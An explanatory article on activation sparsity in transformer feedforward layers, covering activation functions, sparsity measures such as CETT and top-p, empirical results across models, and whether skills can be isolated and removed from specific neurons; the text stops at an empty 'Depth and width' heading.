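# Activation sparsity in pretrained transformers and functional specialization

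## Feedforward neurons, sparse firing and the claim about skills

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a feedforward layer processes each token's vector separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that feedforward layers contain two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

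In many trained transformers, only a small share of a feedforward layer's units, called neurons, are active for any given token. The rest output zero or close to it, and the active ones differ from one token to the next. Researchers call this activation sparsity. It arises in ordinary training without being designed in, and it can save computation because a computer can skip multiplications by zero. It has also encouraged the bolder idea that different parts of the network develop different functions, so that some neurons do arithmetic and others translate. Sceptics reply that the pattern may follow individual words and their immediate surroundings, or may be a by-product of training, and need not correspond to anything a person would call an ability.

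### The layer as a sum of neurons

For a token with vector x, the original feedforward layer computes (leaving out constant terms)

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each term of the sum is one neuron. The neuron's input weights form a vector kᵢ, and the dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the direction of kᵢ and negative when it points away. The activation function σ turns this number into the neuron's activation, which scales a fixed output vector vᵢ. The layer adds up the scaled vectors of all its neurons, and the block adds the total to the token's vector. In practice, the computer does this as two matrix multiplications with σ applied in between.

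The layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so removing a neuron deletes one term and leaves the others for that token in that layer unchanged. Later layers take this sum as input, though, so the removal can affect their outputs too.

The layer processes one vector at a time, but a neuron can respond to more than the current token because attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into x. For example, the word "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. A neuron could in principle respond to the word, the phrase, the topic or the task.

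Geva and colleagues studied what neurons respond to, treating kᵢ as a key that matches a pattern in the text and vᵢ as a value that pushes the prediction towards certain next tokens. They drew 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, collected the 25 stretches of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern that occurred at least three times. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6. A neuron in the lowest layer fired on text ending in the word "substitutes", one in the sixth on military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the top layer on text about television shows. Word endings dominated the lower nine layers, and topics became more common above them. These results partly support both camps, although responding to a topic is not yet an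 ability, and the 25 strongest examples reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires more weakly.

### Activation functions and gates

A neuron's output when kᵢ · x is negative depends on σ. ReLU, the rectified linear unit of the original transformer, returns zero for every negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, multiplies the input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). All three multiply the input by a gate between 0 and 1, and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) treats them together for that reason. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 when the input becomes positive, whereas the GELU and SiLU gates change gradually, so moderately negative inputs still produce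 small negative outputs.

| Input z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.97 |

*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 at an input near −1.28, then rises towards zero as the input becomes more negative. SiLU is never exactly zero for a negative input.

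Most current models complicate the neuron further. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two sets of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and multiplied the results:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

This gated layer needs three weight matrices where the original needed two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. The versions with GELU and SiLU in the gate (GEGLU and SwiGLU) still predicted held-out text better than the ReLU layer. Shazeer had no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

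When a gated neuron's gate is open, the sign of uᵢ · x determines whether the neuron adds vᵢ to the token's vector or subtracts it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe this property in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also found neurons for which weakly negative gate values matter. Such values flip the sign of the neuron's contribution, so treating SiLU as "basically ReLU" would miss part of what these neurons do.

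The definition of a firing neuron depends on the activation function. For ReLU, *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) counts a neuron as activated on a token if its activation is strictly positive. Activation sparsity is then the share of neurons that are not activated, averaged over tokens. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a gated layer with SiLU or GELU, many values are close to zero but none has to be exactly zero. A neuron in such a model counts as firing when its contribution exceeds a stated threshold, so the count depends on the threshold.

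### Skills, selectivity and separability

A skill here is an ability measured by performance on a class of tasks, such as arithmetic or translation. Knowing a fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, does not count as a skill, and neither does recognizing the word "Dublin", which requires even less. The distinction matters because a neuron that responds to a fact or a word is much easier to find than one that supports a skill.

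Selectivity is how much more a neuron, or a group of neurons, responds to one kind of input than to others. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measures it by taking a neuron's highest activation anywhere in a text and checking how well that value separates positive examples from negative ones, such as true factual statements from false ones. This measure is correlational, so it can be high for a neuron that contributes nothing to the model's answer.

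A set of neurons is separable for a skill if removing the set destroys that skill and leaves the others nearly intact. This is a causal property, so testing for it requires intervening on the neurons. One can set their activations to zero or, as Zhang and colleagues did, add noise to them, and then measure performance on that skill and on a good range of others.

A polysemantic neuron fires on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 announcement from the AI company Anthropic, mentions one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Removing such a neuron would disturb the model's processing of all four. Researchers disagree about how common these neurons are. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open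 model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

This dispute probably matters less to the question about skills than it seems to, because a neuron can have one clear meaning without belonging to any particular skill. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata describes a neuron that at first seemed to be an arbitrary mixture. It fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The addresses, once decoded, and the Bengali, once translated, also contained "pr" words.

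Some models are divided into separate parts by design. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many feedforward blocks, called experts, and a router that selects only a few of them to process each token.

### Four claims

The argument from sparse firing to removable skills has four steps, and each says more than the one before.

1. Few neurons fire on any one token.
2. Which neurons fire depends on the input.
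3. That dependence follows skills: arithmetic draws on one set of neurons, translation on another.
4. Removing the neurons tied to a skill removes that skill only.

None of these guarantees the next. A layer could satisfy (1) because the same few neurons fire on every input and the rest are dead, though Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first layer of a T5 model (a Google language model with ReLU layers). A layer whose neurons each respond to particular words satisfies (2), but its firing pattern may have nothing to do with skills.

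The gap between (3) and (4) is easier to overlook. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups neurons into 10 to 20 modules with labels such as programming, mathematics and translation. The labels come from language models' summaries of the texts that activated each module most, which is evidence of selectivity and supports (3) at best. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by comparing the neurons that its analysis finds causally involved in each of 46 tasks. Little overlap between two tasks' neurons makes clean removal plausible but does not demonstrate it. Selectivity can also be a poor guide to a neuron's effect. Tang and colleagues (2024) identified neurons in multilingual models that activate mainly for one language, but when Le and Li (2026) intervened on neurons chosen this way, the neurons scored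 near zero on a measure of language-specific effect. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports both results and concludes that a neuron's preference for a kind of input does not make it necessary for handling that input.

Claim (4) can fail in two ways. Removing the neurons may leave the skill intact, because other neurons or the attention layers can perform it without them. Or it may eliminate other skills along with the intended one, because those skills depended on the same neurons.

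It is also the claim that matters most for safety. Developers worry that a model could help someone write software exploits or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They can train it to refuse, but the ability is then still in the weights, available to anyone who gets around the refusal or retrains the model. They can filter dangerous documents out of the training data, but as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains, a filter either lets some of them through or throws out material that the model needs for harmless purposes. If (4) held in ordinary models, a developer could instead take a finished model, find the neurons tied to the dangerous ability, delete them and release the rest, even if nobody had planned for this during training.

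The evidence so far is mixed. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that skills are often not confined to any removable set of components, while *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning a very small fraction of individual weights impairs the production of harmful text and leaves other abilities largely intact. Some researchers design models to have separable parts instead of relying on ordinary training to produce them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. Success with this approach shows that a transformer can work with separable parts, but doesn't show that they arise in ordinary training.

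### Two networks with eight neurons

A small example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a layer has 8 neurons and exactly 2 fire on each token, so its activation sparsity is 6/8, or 75%. Suppose also that the model's input is only arithmetic and poetry, and that every token is a digit, a function word (such as "the" or "and"), a noun or a punctuation mark (including signs like + and =).

In network A, two of neurons 1–4 fire on each token of arithmetic text, and two of neurons 5–8 fire on each token of poetry. The pair can vary from token to token. In network B, neurons 1 and 2 fire on digits, 3 and 4 on function words, 5 and 6 on nouns, and 7 and 8 on punctuation, whatever the text is about.

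| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Few neurons fire | yes, 2 of 8 | yes, 2 of 8 |
| (2) Firing depends on the input | yes | yes |
| (3) The dependence follows skills | yes | no, it follows the kind of token |
| (4) A skill has its own removable neurons | yes, delete 1–4 or 5–8 | no |

Deleting neurons 1–4 from A removes the layer's entire contribution to arithmetic text and leaves its output on poetry unchanged. (In a real transformer, with dozens of layers, another layer might still make up for the loss.) No deletion in B has both effects. Arithmetic text contains all four kinds of token, so silencing every neuron it uses silences the whole layer, which also removes the layer's contribution to poetry.

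Yet it is easy to mistake B for A. Suppose 40% of the tokens in the arithmetic text are digits, compared with 2% in the poetry. Neurons 1 and 2 then fire twenty times as often on arithmetic, and a researcher who ranks neurons by selectivity will label them arithmetic neurons. Deleting them will hurt arithmetic, which seems to confirm the label. But it will equally hurt the rare line of verse that contains a date, and it won't change the layer's output on "twelve minus five" written in words.

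Checking whether each neuron has a clean meaning does not help either, because every neuron in B has one, while a neuron in A might fire on "7", "minus" and "therefore", which have no obvious meaning in common.

Holding the token fixed and changing the task distinguishes the two networks. If both receive the digit 7, once in "7 + 5 = 12" and once in a poem about 7 swans, a different pair of neurons fires each time in A, while neurons 1 and 2 fire both times in B.

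## How activation sparsity is defined and how much of it there is

In the eight-neuron example, exactly two neurons fired on each token, so the layer's sparsity was 75% by any definition. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the number that fire varies from token to token. In most current models, almost no neurons output exactly zero, so researchers have to decide what counts as firing, and the sparsity they report depends heavily on that decision.

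### Counting zeros in ReLU models

Sparsity is easiest to define in ReLU models, where it is the share of activations that are zero. Li and colleagues named the lazy neuron phenomenon. They credit an earlier paper for the observation in transformers, but they measured it much more widely.

Their main language model was T5-Base, which has 12 encoder layers that read the input and 12 decoder layers that write the output, each with 3,072 neurons. They trained it to fill in missing stretches of web text. Before training, about 50% of the activations were nonzero, because random weights make kᵢ · x positive about half the time. By the end of training, the average over all 24 layers was 2.7% (the paper's abstract gives 3.0%), or about 83 neurons per layer for each token. The densest layer had 12.0% and the sparsest 1.1%. The figures were almost the same on text the model had not seen in training.

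Activations were also sparse in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. On average, 6.3% of its activations were nonzero. The model normally uses GELU, so Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU to get zeros they could count, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

More recent measurements of sparsity are also high, though they vary. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, wanted to save memory during training by not storing zeros. They examined Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses squared ReLU, an activation function that squares positive inputs and returns zero for negative ones. On average, 92.73% of its activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.76% in each of 256 batches of text. They also found that sparsity in a much smaller model rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Cetin, Peluchetti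 and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU in the gates of its gated layers. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active, a sparsity of about 84%. These models differ in size, activation function and training data, all of which can affect sparsity.

### Sparse tokens and rarely firing neurons

In principle, the same 83 neurons could fire on every token while the other 2,989 did nothing.

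Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron fired in the first encoder layer of a pretrained T5-Base, using 800 pieces of text of 512 tokens each, or 409,600 tokens in all. A few neurons fired on around half of the tokens. About 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, and 99% fired on more than 1%. Every neuron fired at least once, though the least active fired on only about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times. The other layers looked similar.

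This excludes the possibility that a small fixed group does all the work, but it leaves open what makes a neuron fire.

The check was necessary because the average share of neurons firing per token determines only the average of the neurons' firing frequencies. Let aₜᵢ be 1 if neuron i fires on token t and 0 otherwise, for T tokens and N neurons. The activation ratio on token t is the mean of aₜᵢ over neurons, and the firing frequency of neuron i is its mean over tokens. Averaging either of them over the remaining index gives the same number:

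(1/TN) Σₜ Σᵢ aₜᵢ

The spread of firing frequencies around that number can range from zero to extreme. For example, two layers could each have 100 neurons and process 1,000 tokens, with 10 neurons per layer firing on every token.

| | Layer C | Layer D |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons firing per token | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Activation sparsity | 90% | 90% |
| Neurons that ever fire | 10 | 100 |
| Firing frequency | 100% for ten neurons, 0% for ninety | 10% for every neuron |

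In layer C, the same 10 neurons fire on every input and the other 90 never fire, so it is equivalent to a dense layer of 10 neurons. Layer D is equally sparse, but every one of its neurons fires on some inputs.

Real layers can come close to this contrast. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons fired on a single token, at least once in a 512-token sequence, and at least once in a batch of 16 such sequences (8,192 tokens).

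| Layer | Fire on one token (average) | Fire somewhere in a sequence | Fire somewhere in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Third | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers activate similar numbers of neurons per token, but over a batch the first layer uses about 4,400 neurons and the last about 31,300. Dividing the per-token number by the per-batch number gives the average firing frequency of the neurons used, which is about 31% in the first layer and 3% in the last.

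A neuron that does not fire in a batch of 8,192 tokens may still fire on other tokens. The least active neuron in the T5 layer fired about once in 100,000 tokens, so a batch of this size would usually miss it. Wild and Anderson therefore tested whether the neurons that did not fire mattered. At step 50,000 of a million-step training run, they took every neuron that had not fired in the current batch, about 30% of all neurons, and held it at zero for the rest of training. This made no statistical difference to the model's accuracy over the remaining steps. When they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, performance collapsed.

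So a layer can have many unused neurons, although Li and colleagues found none in T5. Other researchers have also found dead neurons in the early layers of OPT, a family of models from Meta. The difference from T5 may be related to width, since Wild and Anderson's layers have more than ten times as many neurons as T5-Base's. Training settings matter too. When Wild and Anderson cut the peak learning rate (the maximum size of the training steps) to a third, the share of first-layer neurons in use over a batch rose from 13.3% to 37.4%.

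### Differences between layers

The studies disagree about which layers are sparsest. Li and colleagues found that the first few and last few layers were denser than the middle ones in both T5 and ViT. In Wild and Anderson's model, the middle layers were the densest per token and the last two were the sparsest. Cetin and colleagues trained a version of their model with a mild penalty on large activations, which cut the average to fewer than 30 active neurons per layer. Its first two layers were the least active, and the number of active neurons then rose to a peak in the first half of the network.

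These are different kinds of model, and the penalty may have changed how sparsity varies across layers as well as how much of it there is. Even within one design, a layer's position may not determine how sparse it is. When Wild and Anderson trained a 14-layer version, one of its middle layers used a very small share of its neurons over a batch, much as the first layer had in the six-layer version.

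Wild and Anderson suggest that the early and late layers of their network differ because they represent information differently, though they did not test this directly. In their account, tokens in the early layers share a small set of neurons, and the exact size of each activation carries the information. Neurons in the later layers work more like switches, and the information lies in which of them are on. How often a neuron fires does limit how specialized it can be, however. A neuron that fires on a third of all tokens is very unlikely to be specific to a skill that the text rarely requires. A neuron that fires on 3% of tokens could be, but it could equally well be responding to a common word.

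The number of neurons that fire also varies from token to token, which an average hides. In Cetin and colleagues' model, the most neurons that fired in a layer on any one token was often more than ten times the layer's mean. The fewest neurons fired on parts of web addresses, such as "nih" and "gov", and on word fragments such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to guess. The most fired on words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" and on the first few tokens of a text, whatever they were.

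### Fixed thresholds and CETT

Counting exact zeros is nearly useless for models that use SiLU or GELU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports the rate of exact zeros in 1.5-billion-parameter models and lists SiLU as "not sparse". The obvious solution is to choose a small threshold ε and ignore every neuron whose activation is below it.

*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that discarding every activation below a threshold ε works badly because it removes all negative activations, including those large enough to matter. Using the absolute value fixes that, but it is then hard to find one threshold that suits all layers. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) had measured the outputs of individual neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, which uses SiLU gates, and found that their average size grows with depth. A threshold low enough for the early layers would therefore count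 almost every neuron in the late layers as firing, and one high enough for the late layers would count almost none in the early layers.

In a gated layer, the gate is also only one factor in a neuron's output, nᵢ(x) = σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ. If uᵢ · x is zero, the neuron contributes nothing however wide its gate is open. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the threshold with the length of the whole output vector, ‖nᵢ(x)‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They then asked how much the layer's output would change without the neurons that fall below the threshold. They named the answer CETT, for "cumulative errors of tail truncation":

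CETT(x) = ‖Σᵢ∈D nᵢ(x)‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖, where D = {i : ‖nᵢ(x)‖ < ε}

D is the set of neurons below the threshold, and the numerator is the error from skipping them. A CETT of 0.2 means that the error is a fifth as long as the full output vector.

Because of the sum inside the numerator, the error depends heavily on the directions of the skipped outputs. Suppose the full output has length 1 and a layer skips 100 neurons whose outputs each have length 0.01. If all 100 point the same way, the error is 1.0, as large as the output itself. If they are at right angles to one another, it is only √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, and if they come in opposing pairs, it is zero. The error from skipping a weak neuron therefore depends in part on which other neurons the layer skips with it.

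This method sets the same limit on CETT for every layer and finds the largest threshold for each layer that keeps its average error within that limit. The model's sparsity is the share of neurons in D, averaged over tokens and layers. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping about 70% of neurons produced a CETT of 0.2 and lowered the model's average score on a set of standard tests by only about 1%. Skipping 95% lowered the score by more than 5%.

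The limit of 0.2 is still arbitrary. Luo and colleagues instead set the limit by its effect on the model's predictions. Their measure, CETT-PPL-1%, is the sparsity at which perplexity on held-out text has risen by 1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

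They find the right limit by binary search. Starting with the range from 0 to 1, they try the midpoint, skip the neurons this limit allows, and compute the perplexity. If it has risen by less than 1%, they continue in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half, until the range is negligibly small. This works because perplexity rises steadily with the CETT limit.

The 1% figure came from experiments on ten models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, five with ReLU and five with SiLU. The table shows the average change in test scores, in percentage points, for each rise in perplexity that Luo and colleagues allowed.

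| Allowed rise in perplexity | Commonsense reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 5% | −0.50 | −2.21 |
| 10% | −0.45 | −3.64 |

They also compared CETT with three simpler rules: counting zeros, keeping a fixed number of the strongest neurons in every layer (top-k), and using one threshold for all layers. For the same number of active neurons, CETT increased perplexity the least.

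### The top-p rule and critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues wanted a rule that they could apply to any model without first searching for thresholds. Their top-p rule keeps the largest entries of a vector until those entries account for a chosen fraction p of the total, ignoring signs. For a vector v with n entries, it picks the mask m of zeros and ones that satisfies

minimize Σᵢ mᵢ subject to Σᵢ mᵢ|vᵢ| ≥ p Σᵢ|vᵢ|

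and the sparsity is the share of zeros in m.

Suppose a gated layer has six neurons, and their values σ(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) for some token are

v = (5, −0.2, 0.5, −3, 0.3, 1)

The absolute values, from largest to smallest, are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 10. With p = 0.9, the absolute values of the entries kept must total at least 9. The running total reaches 5, then 8, then 9, so the rule keeps the three largest entries. The vector becomes (5, 0, 0, −3, 0, 1), with a sparsity of 50%. A different p can give a different sparsity for the same vector.

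| p | Total required | Entries kept | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 5, −3 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5, −3, 1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 5, −3, 1, 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | all six | 0% |

Multiplying every entry of v by ten changes none of these results, so the rule works across layers whose values differ in overall size. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would also remove three entries from v, but it would remove none after the multiplication.

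The rule is sensitive to outliers. If the first entry were 500 instead of 5, it alone would exceed 90% of the total, and the sparsity would jump to 83% with the other five neurons unchanged. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such outliers explain some unusually high sparsity values in the gates of Google's Gemma3-27B. Unlike CETT, the rule also doesn't account for the lengths of the output vectors vᵢ, so it can discard a neuron with a small activation but a large effect.

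To choose p, Szatkowski and colleagues tried a range of values, applied each one to all layers, and measured accuracy on nine standard tests of general knowledge, reading and reasoning. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. It was 52% for LLaMA3.1-8B and 61% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

Those figures are for the neurons' full values, as in the example. The same procedure gave 28% for the LLaMA model and 37% for the Qwen model when applied to the gates alone. For LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps, critical sparsity also varied by test, from 51% on a test of ambiguous pronouns to 83% on one of everyday physical reasoning. A model's critical sparsity therefore depends on both the vector and the tests used.

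Top-p and top-k gave very similar trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy in these experiments. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their sparsity figures as lower bounds, because a rule adapted to each layer might remove more neurons for the same loss of accuracy.

### Silent neurons and neurons the model can do without

Counting exact zeros gives the share of neurons that contribute nothing to the layer's output for a token. CETT-PPL-1% and critical sparsity give the share that can be left out, on average, without making the model noticeably worse on certain tests. Papers report both as percentages and call both "activation sparsity", but the two can't be compared directly.

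The sparsity of a single ReLU layer can depend on the definition used. For the activations (5, 0, 0.3, 3, 0, 1.7), exact sparsity is 33% because two of the six are zero, while top-p sparsity with p = 0.9 is 50% because only 5, 3 and 1.7 are kept. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found that the activation ratio under CETT-PPL-1% was 61% lower than the share of nonzero activations. A reduction of that size would lower an activation ratio of 20% to 7.8%.

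| Model | Measure | Share of neurons not firing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | exact zeros | 97% | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H-8B | exact zeros | 93% | Zhu and colleagues |
| 1.5B model with ReLU gates | exact zeros | 84% | Cetin and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2 7B | CETT of 0.2 | 70% | Zhang and colleagues |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | critical sparsity (top-p) | 52% | Szatkowski and colleagues |

The figures in the last two rows both correspond to a performance loss of about 1%, but the researchers used different tests and different rules for choosing which neurons to skip. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that LLaMA became less sparse between versions.

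Tolerance measures can also miss the loss of a single ability, because they rely on an average. Suppose that arithmetic makes up 1% of the text on which a researcher measures perplexity. A 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise of about 0.01 in the average loss. If all of that rise fell on the arithmetic, the loss on those tokens would increase by about 1, and the model would typically give the correct token 2.7 times less probability than before, yet the sparsity figure would still look harmless. Luo and colleagues' test scores could not have revealed such damage, because their models were too small to do better than chance on the mathematics and programming tests they tried. They acknowledge that the measure depends on the choice of validation data.

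A sparsity of 70% does not mean that a developer could delete 70% of the neurons, because the model skips a different set on each token, and a neuron that is negligible on one token may be essential on the next. In the T5 layer that Li and colleagues examined, about 97% of neurons or somewhat fewer were silent on any given token. But every neuron fired somewhere in the sample, so deleting any one would have changed the layer's output on at least a few tokens.

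## How activation function, model size and training data change sparsity

Experiments that vary one factor at a time can show what makes a model sparse, while comparisons between unrelated models cannot. In these experiments, the activation function has the largest effect. More training data makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser. The results for model size conflict, partly because researchers have used different measures and enlarged their models in different ways.

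### Swapping in ReLU

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, once for each of several activation functions. They treated all of these as versions of one formula:

f(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᵝᶻ)

The constant β controls how sharply the gate closes for negative inputs. Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 approximates GELU, and as β grows, f approaches ReLU. Sparsity rose with β, while the models' test scores stayed very similar. Models with SiLU or GELU sometimes scored slightly higher, but Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a ReLU model can match them with slightly longer training.

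They also converted pretrained models to ReLU. They replaced GELU in Falcon 7B and SiLU in the gates of Llama 7B, then trained each model on another 30 billion tokens.

| Model | Share of activations that are exactly zero | Average accuracy on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B with ReLU | 94% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B with ReLU | 62% | 67.1% |

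The average losses are small, but the losses on some tests are larger. Falcon's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 69.2%, while its score on the trivia questions of TriviaQA hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the short retraining is partly responsible, since 30 billion tokens is about 3% of Llama's original training data.

The jump from 1% to 94% also exaggerates how much Falcon changed, because GELU's tiny outputs don't count as zeros. The inputs to the activation function kept nearly the same distribution throughout the retraining, so most of them must have been negative from the start. Replacing GELU with ReLU turned their small outputs into zeros.

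Because the inputs barely shift, a developer can predict a converted model's sparsity before retraining, and can also adjust that sparsity. Mirzadeh and colleagues subtracted a constant from each input before applying ReLU, so that small positive inputs also produced zero. This raised sparsity to as much as 90%, with performance similar to ordinary ReLU's.

To compare activation functions more fairly, Luo and colleagues used CETT-PPL-1%, which works for all of them and counts the neurons a model can skip before its perplexity rises by 1%. They applied it to pairs of models that differed only in using ReLU or SiLU. With enough training data, the ReLU models needed 6–8% of their neurons per token and the SiLU models 38–41%. At 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU model scored 60.0% on commonsense reasoning and 53.2% on reading comprehension, while the SiLU model scored 59.6% and 54.8%. Two models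 can evidently have about the same ability even when one uses five times as many neurons per token as the other.

### Squared ReLU and built-in sparsity

Some current models, including Nvidia's Nemotron family, use squared ReLU. It outputs zero for exactly the same inputs as ReLU, but widens the relative gaps between the nonzero activations. For example, the activations (5, 0, 0.3, 3, 0, 1.7) become (25, 0, 0.09, 9, 0, 2.89), and the two largest make up 92% of the total instead of 80%. Under the top-p rule with p = 0.9, sparsity rises from 50% to 67%, although the share of exact zeros stays at 33%.

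The squaring therefore does not directly cause the 93% of exact zeros that Zhu and colleagues measured in Nemotron-H-8B. They found only 82% in a 162-million-parameter transformer with the same activation function. But Nemotron-H also replaces much of its attention with Mamba layers, which pass information along a text in a different way, so this comparison does not show that size caused the gap.

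Developers can also push sparsity up during training. Cetin and colleagues did so with their penalty on large activations, a term added to the training loss:

λ × (the average of |h| over all tokens, neurons and layers)

Here h is a neuron's full value, the product of its gate and its second input. A larger λ penalizes activity more, so neurons that reduce the prediction error only slightly become inactive. Mild penalties raised sparsity from about 84% to over 99% with a negligible effect on test performance.

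Another method fixes the number of active neurons. Li and colleagues trained T5 models in which each layer kept its k largest activations and set the others to zero. In a 3-billion-parameter version with 16,384 neurons per layer, they set k to 128, so fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons were active on any token. This model's accuracy on its training task fell by only about 0.3%.

Szatkowski and colleagues note that Google's Gemma 3n has layers designed for activation sparsity. They trace these layers to *Spark Transformer*, a 2025 paper by several of the researchers who had described the lazy neuron phenomenon. Designers partly choose the level of sparsity in models like this, so a high level is weak evidence about how the network has organized itself.

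### The amount of training data

To find out how sparsity changes as training goes on, Luo and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, each with ReLU and with SiLU. They measured the activation ratio at many points during training and fitted a curve to each model. The ReLU models followed

A(D) = exp(−cDᵅ + b) + A₀

and the SiLU models followed

A(D) = −c/Dᵅ + A₀

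where D is the amount of training data in billions of tokens and A₀ is the activation ratio that the curve approaches as D grows without limit. The constants α, b and c differ from model to model, with α and c always positive. In the first formula, the exponential term shrinks towards zero as D grows, so the activation ratio falls towards A₀. In the second, the subtracted term shrinks, so the ratio rises towards A₀.

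The constants that Luo and colleagues report give the following activation ratios.

| Model | After 10 billion tokens | After 100 billion tokens | Limit (A₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B, ReLU | 7.9% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 1.2B, ReLU | 9.8% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.1B, SiLU | 37.5% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| 1.2B, SiLU | 32.4% | 37.6% | 38.2% |

Both formulas describe the measurements but do not explain why sparsity changes in opposite directions for the two activation functions, and the reason is not obvious. These changes are also much smaller than the gap in sparsity between ReLU and SiLU, which more training data does not close.

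Luo and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds beyond these sizes by training a 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model on nearly 800 billion tokens. The same type of curve fitted its activation ratio well, with a limit of 6.48% (93.52% sparsity) that the curve had almost reached by the end of training.

Less is known about how the content of training data affects sparsity than about how the amount does. Luo and colleagues think the mixture of training data could matter considerably, but they did not vary it. They cite earlier work by Song and colleagues, which found that models were sparser when reading highly formatted text, such as code and multiple-choice questions, but this does not show how training on such text affects sparsity. In vision, Li and colleagues compared transformers trained on two versions of the ImageNet image collection, one with about ten times as many images and 21 times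 as many categories as the other, and found little difference in sparsity. If each category needed its own neurons, one might expect the larger collection to affect sparsity more, though each image belongs to only one category in both versions.

### Depth and width

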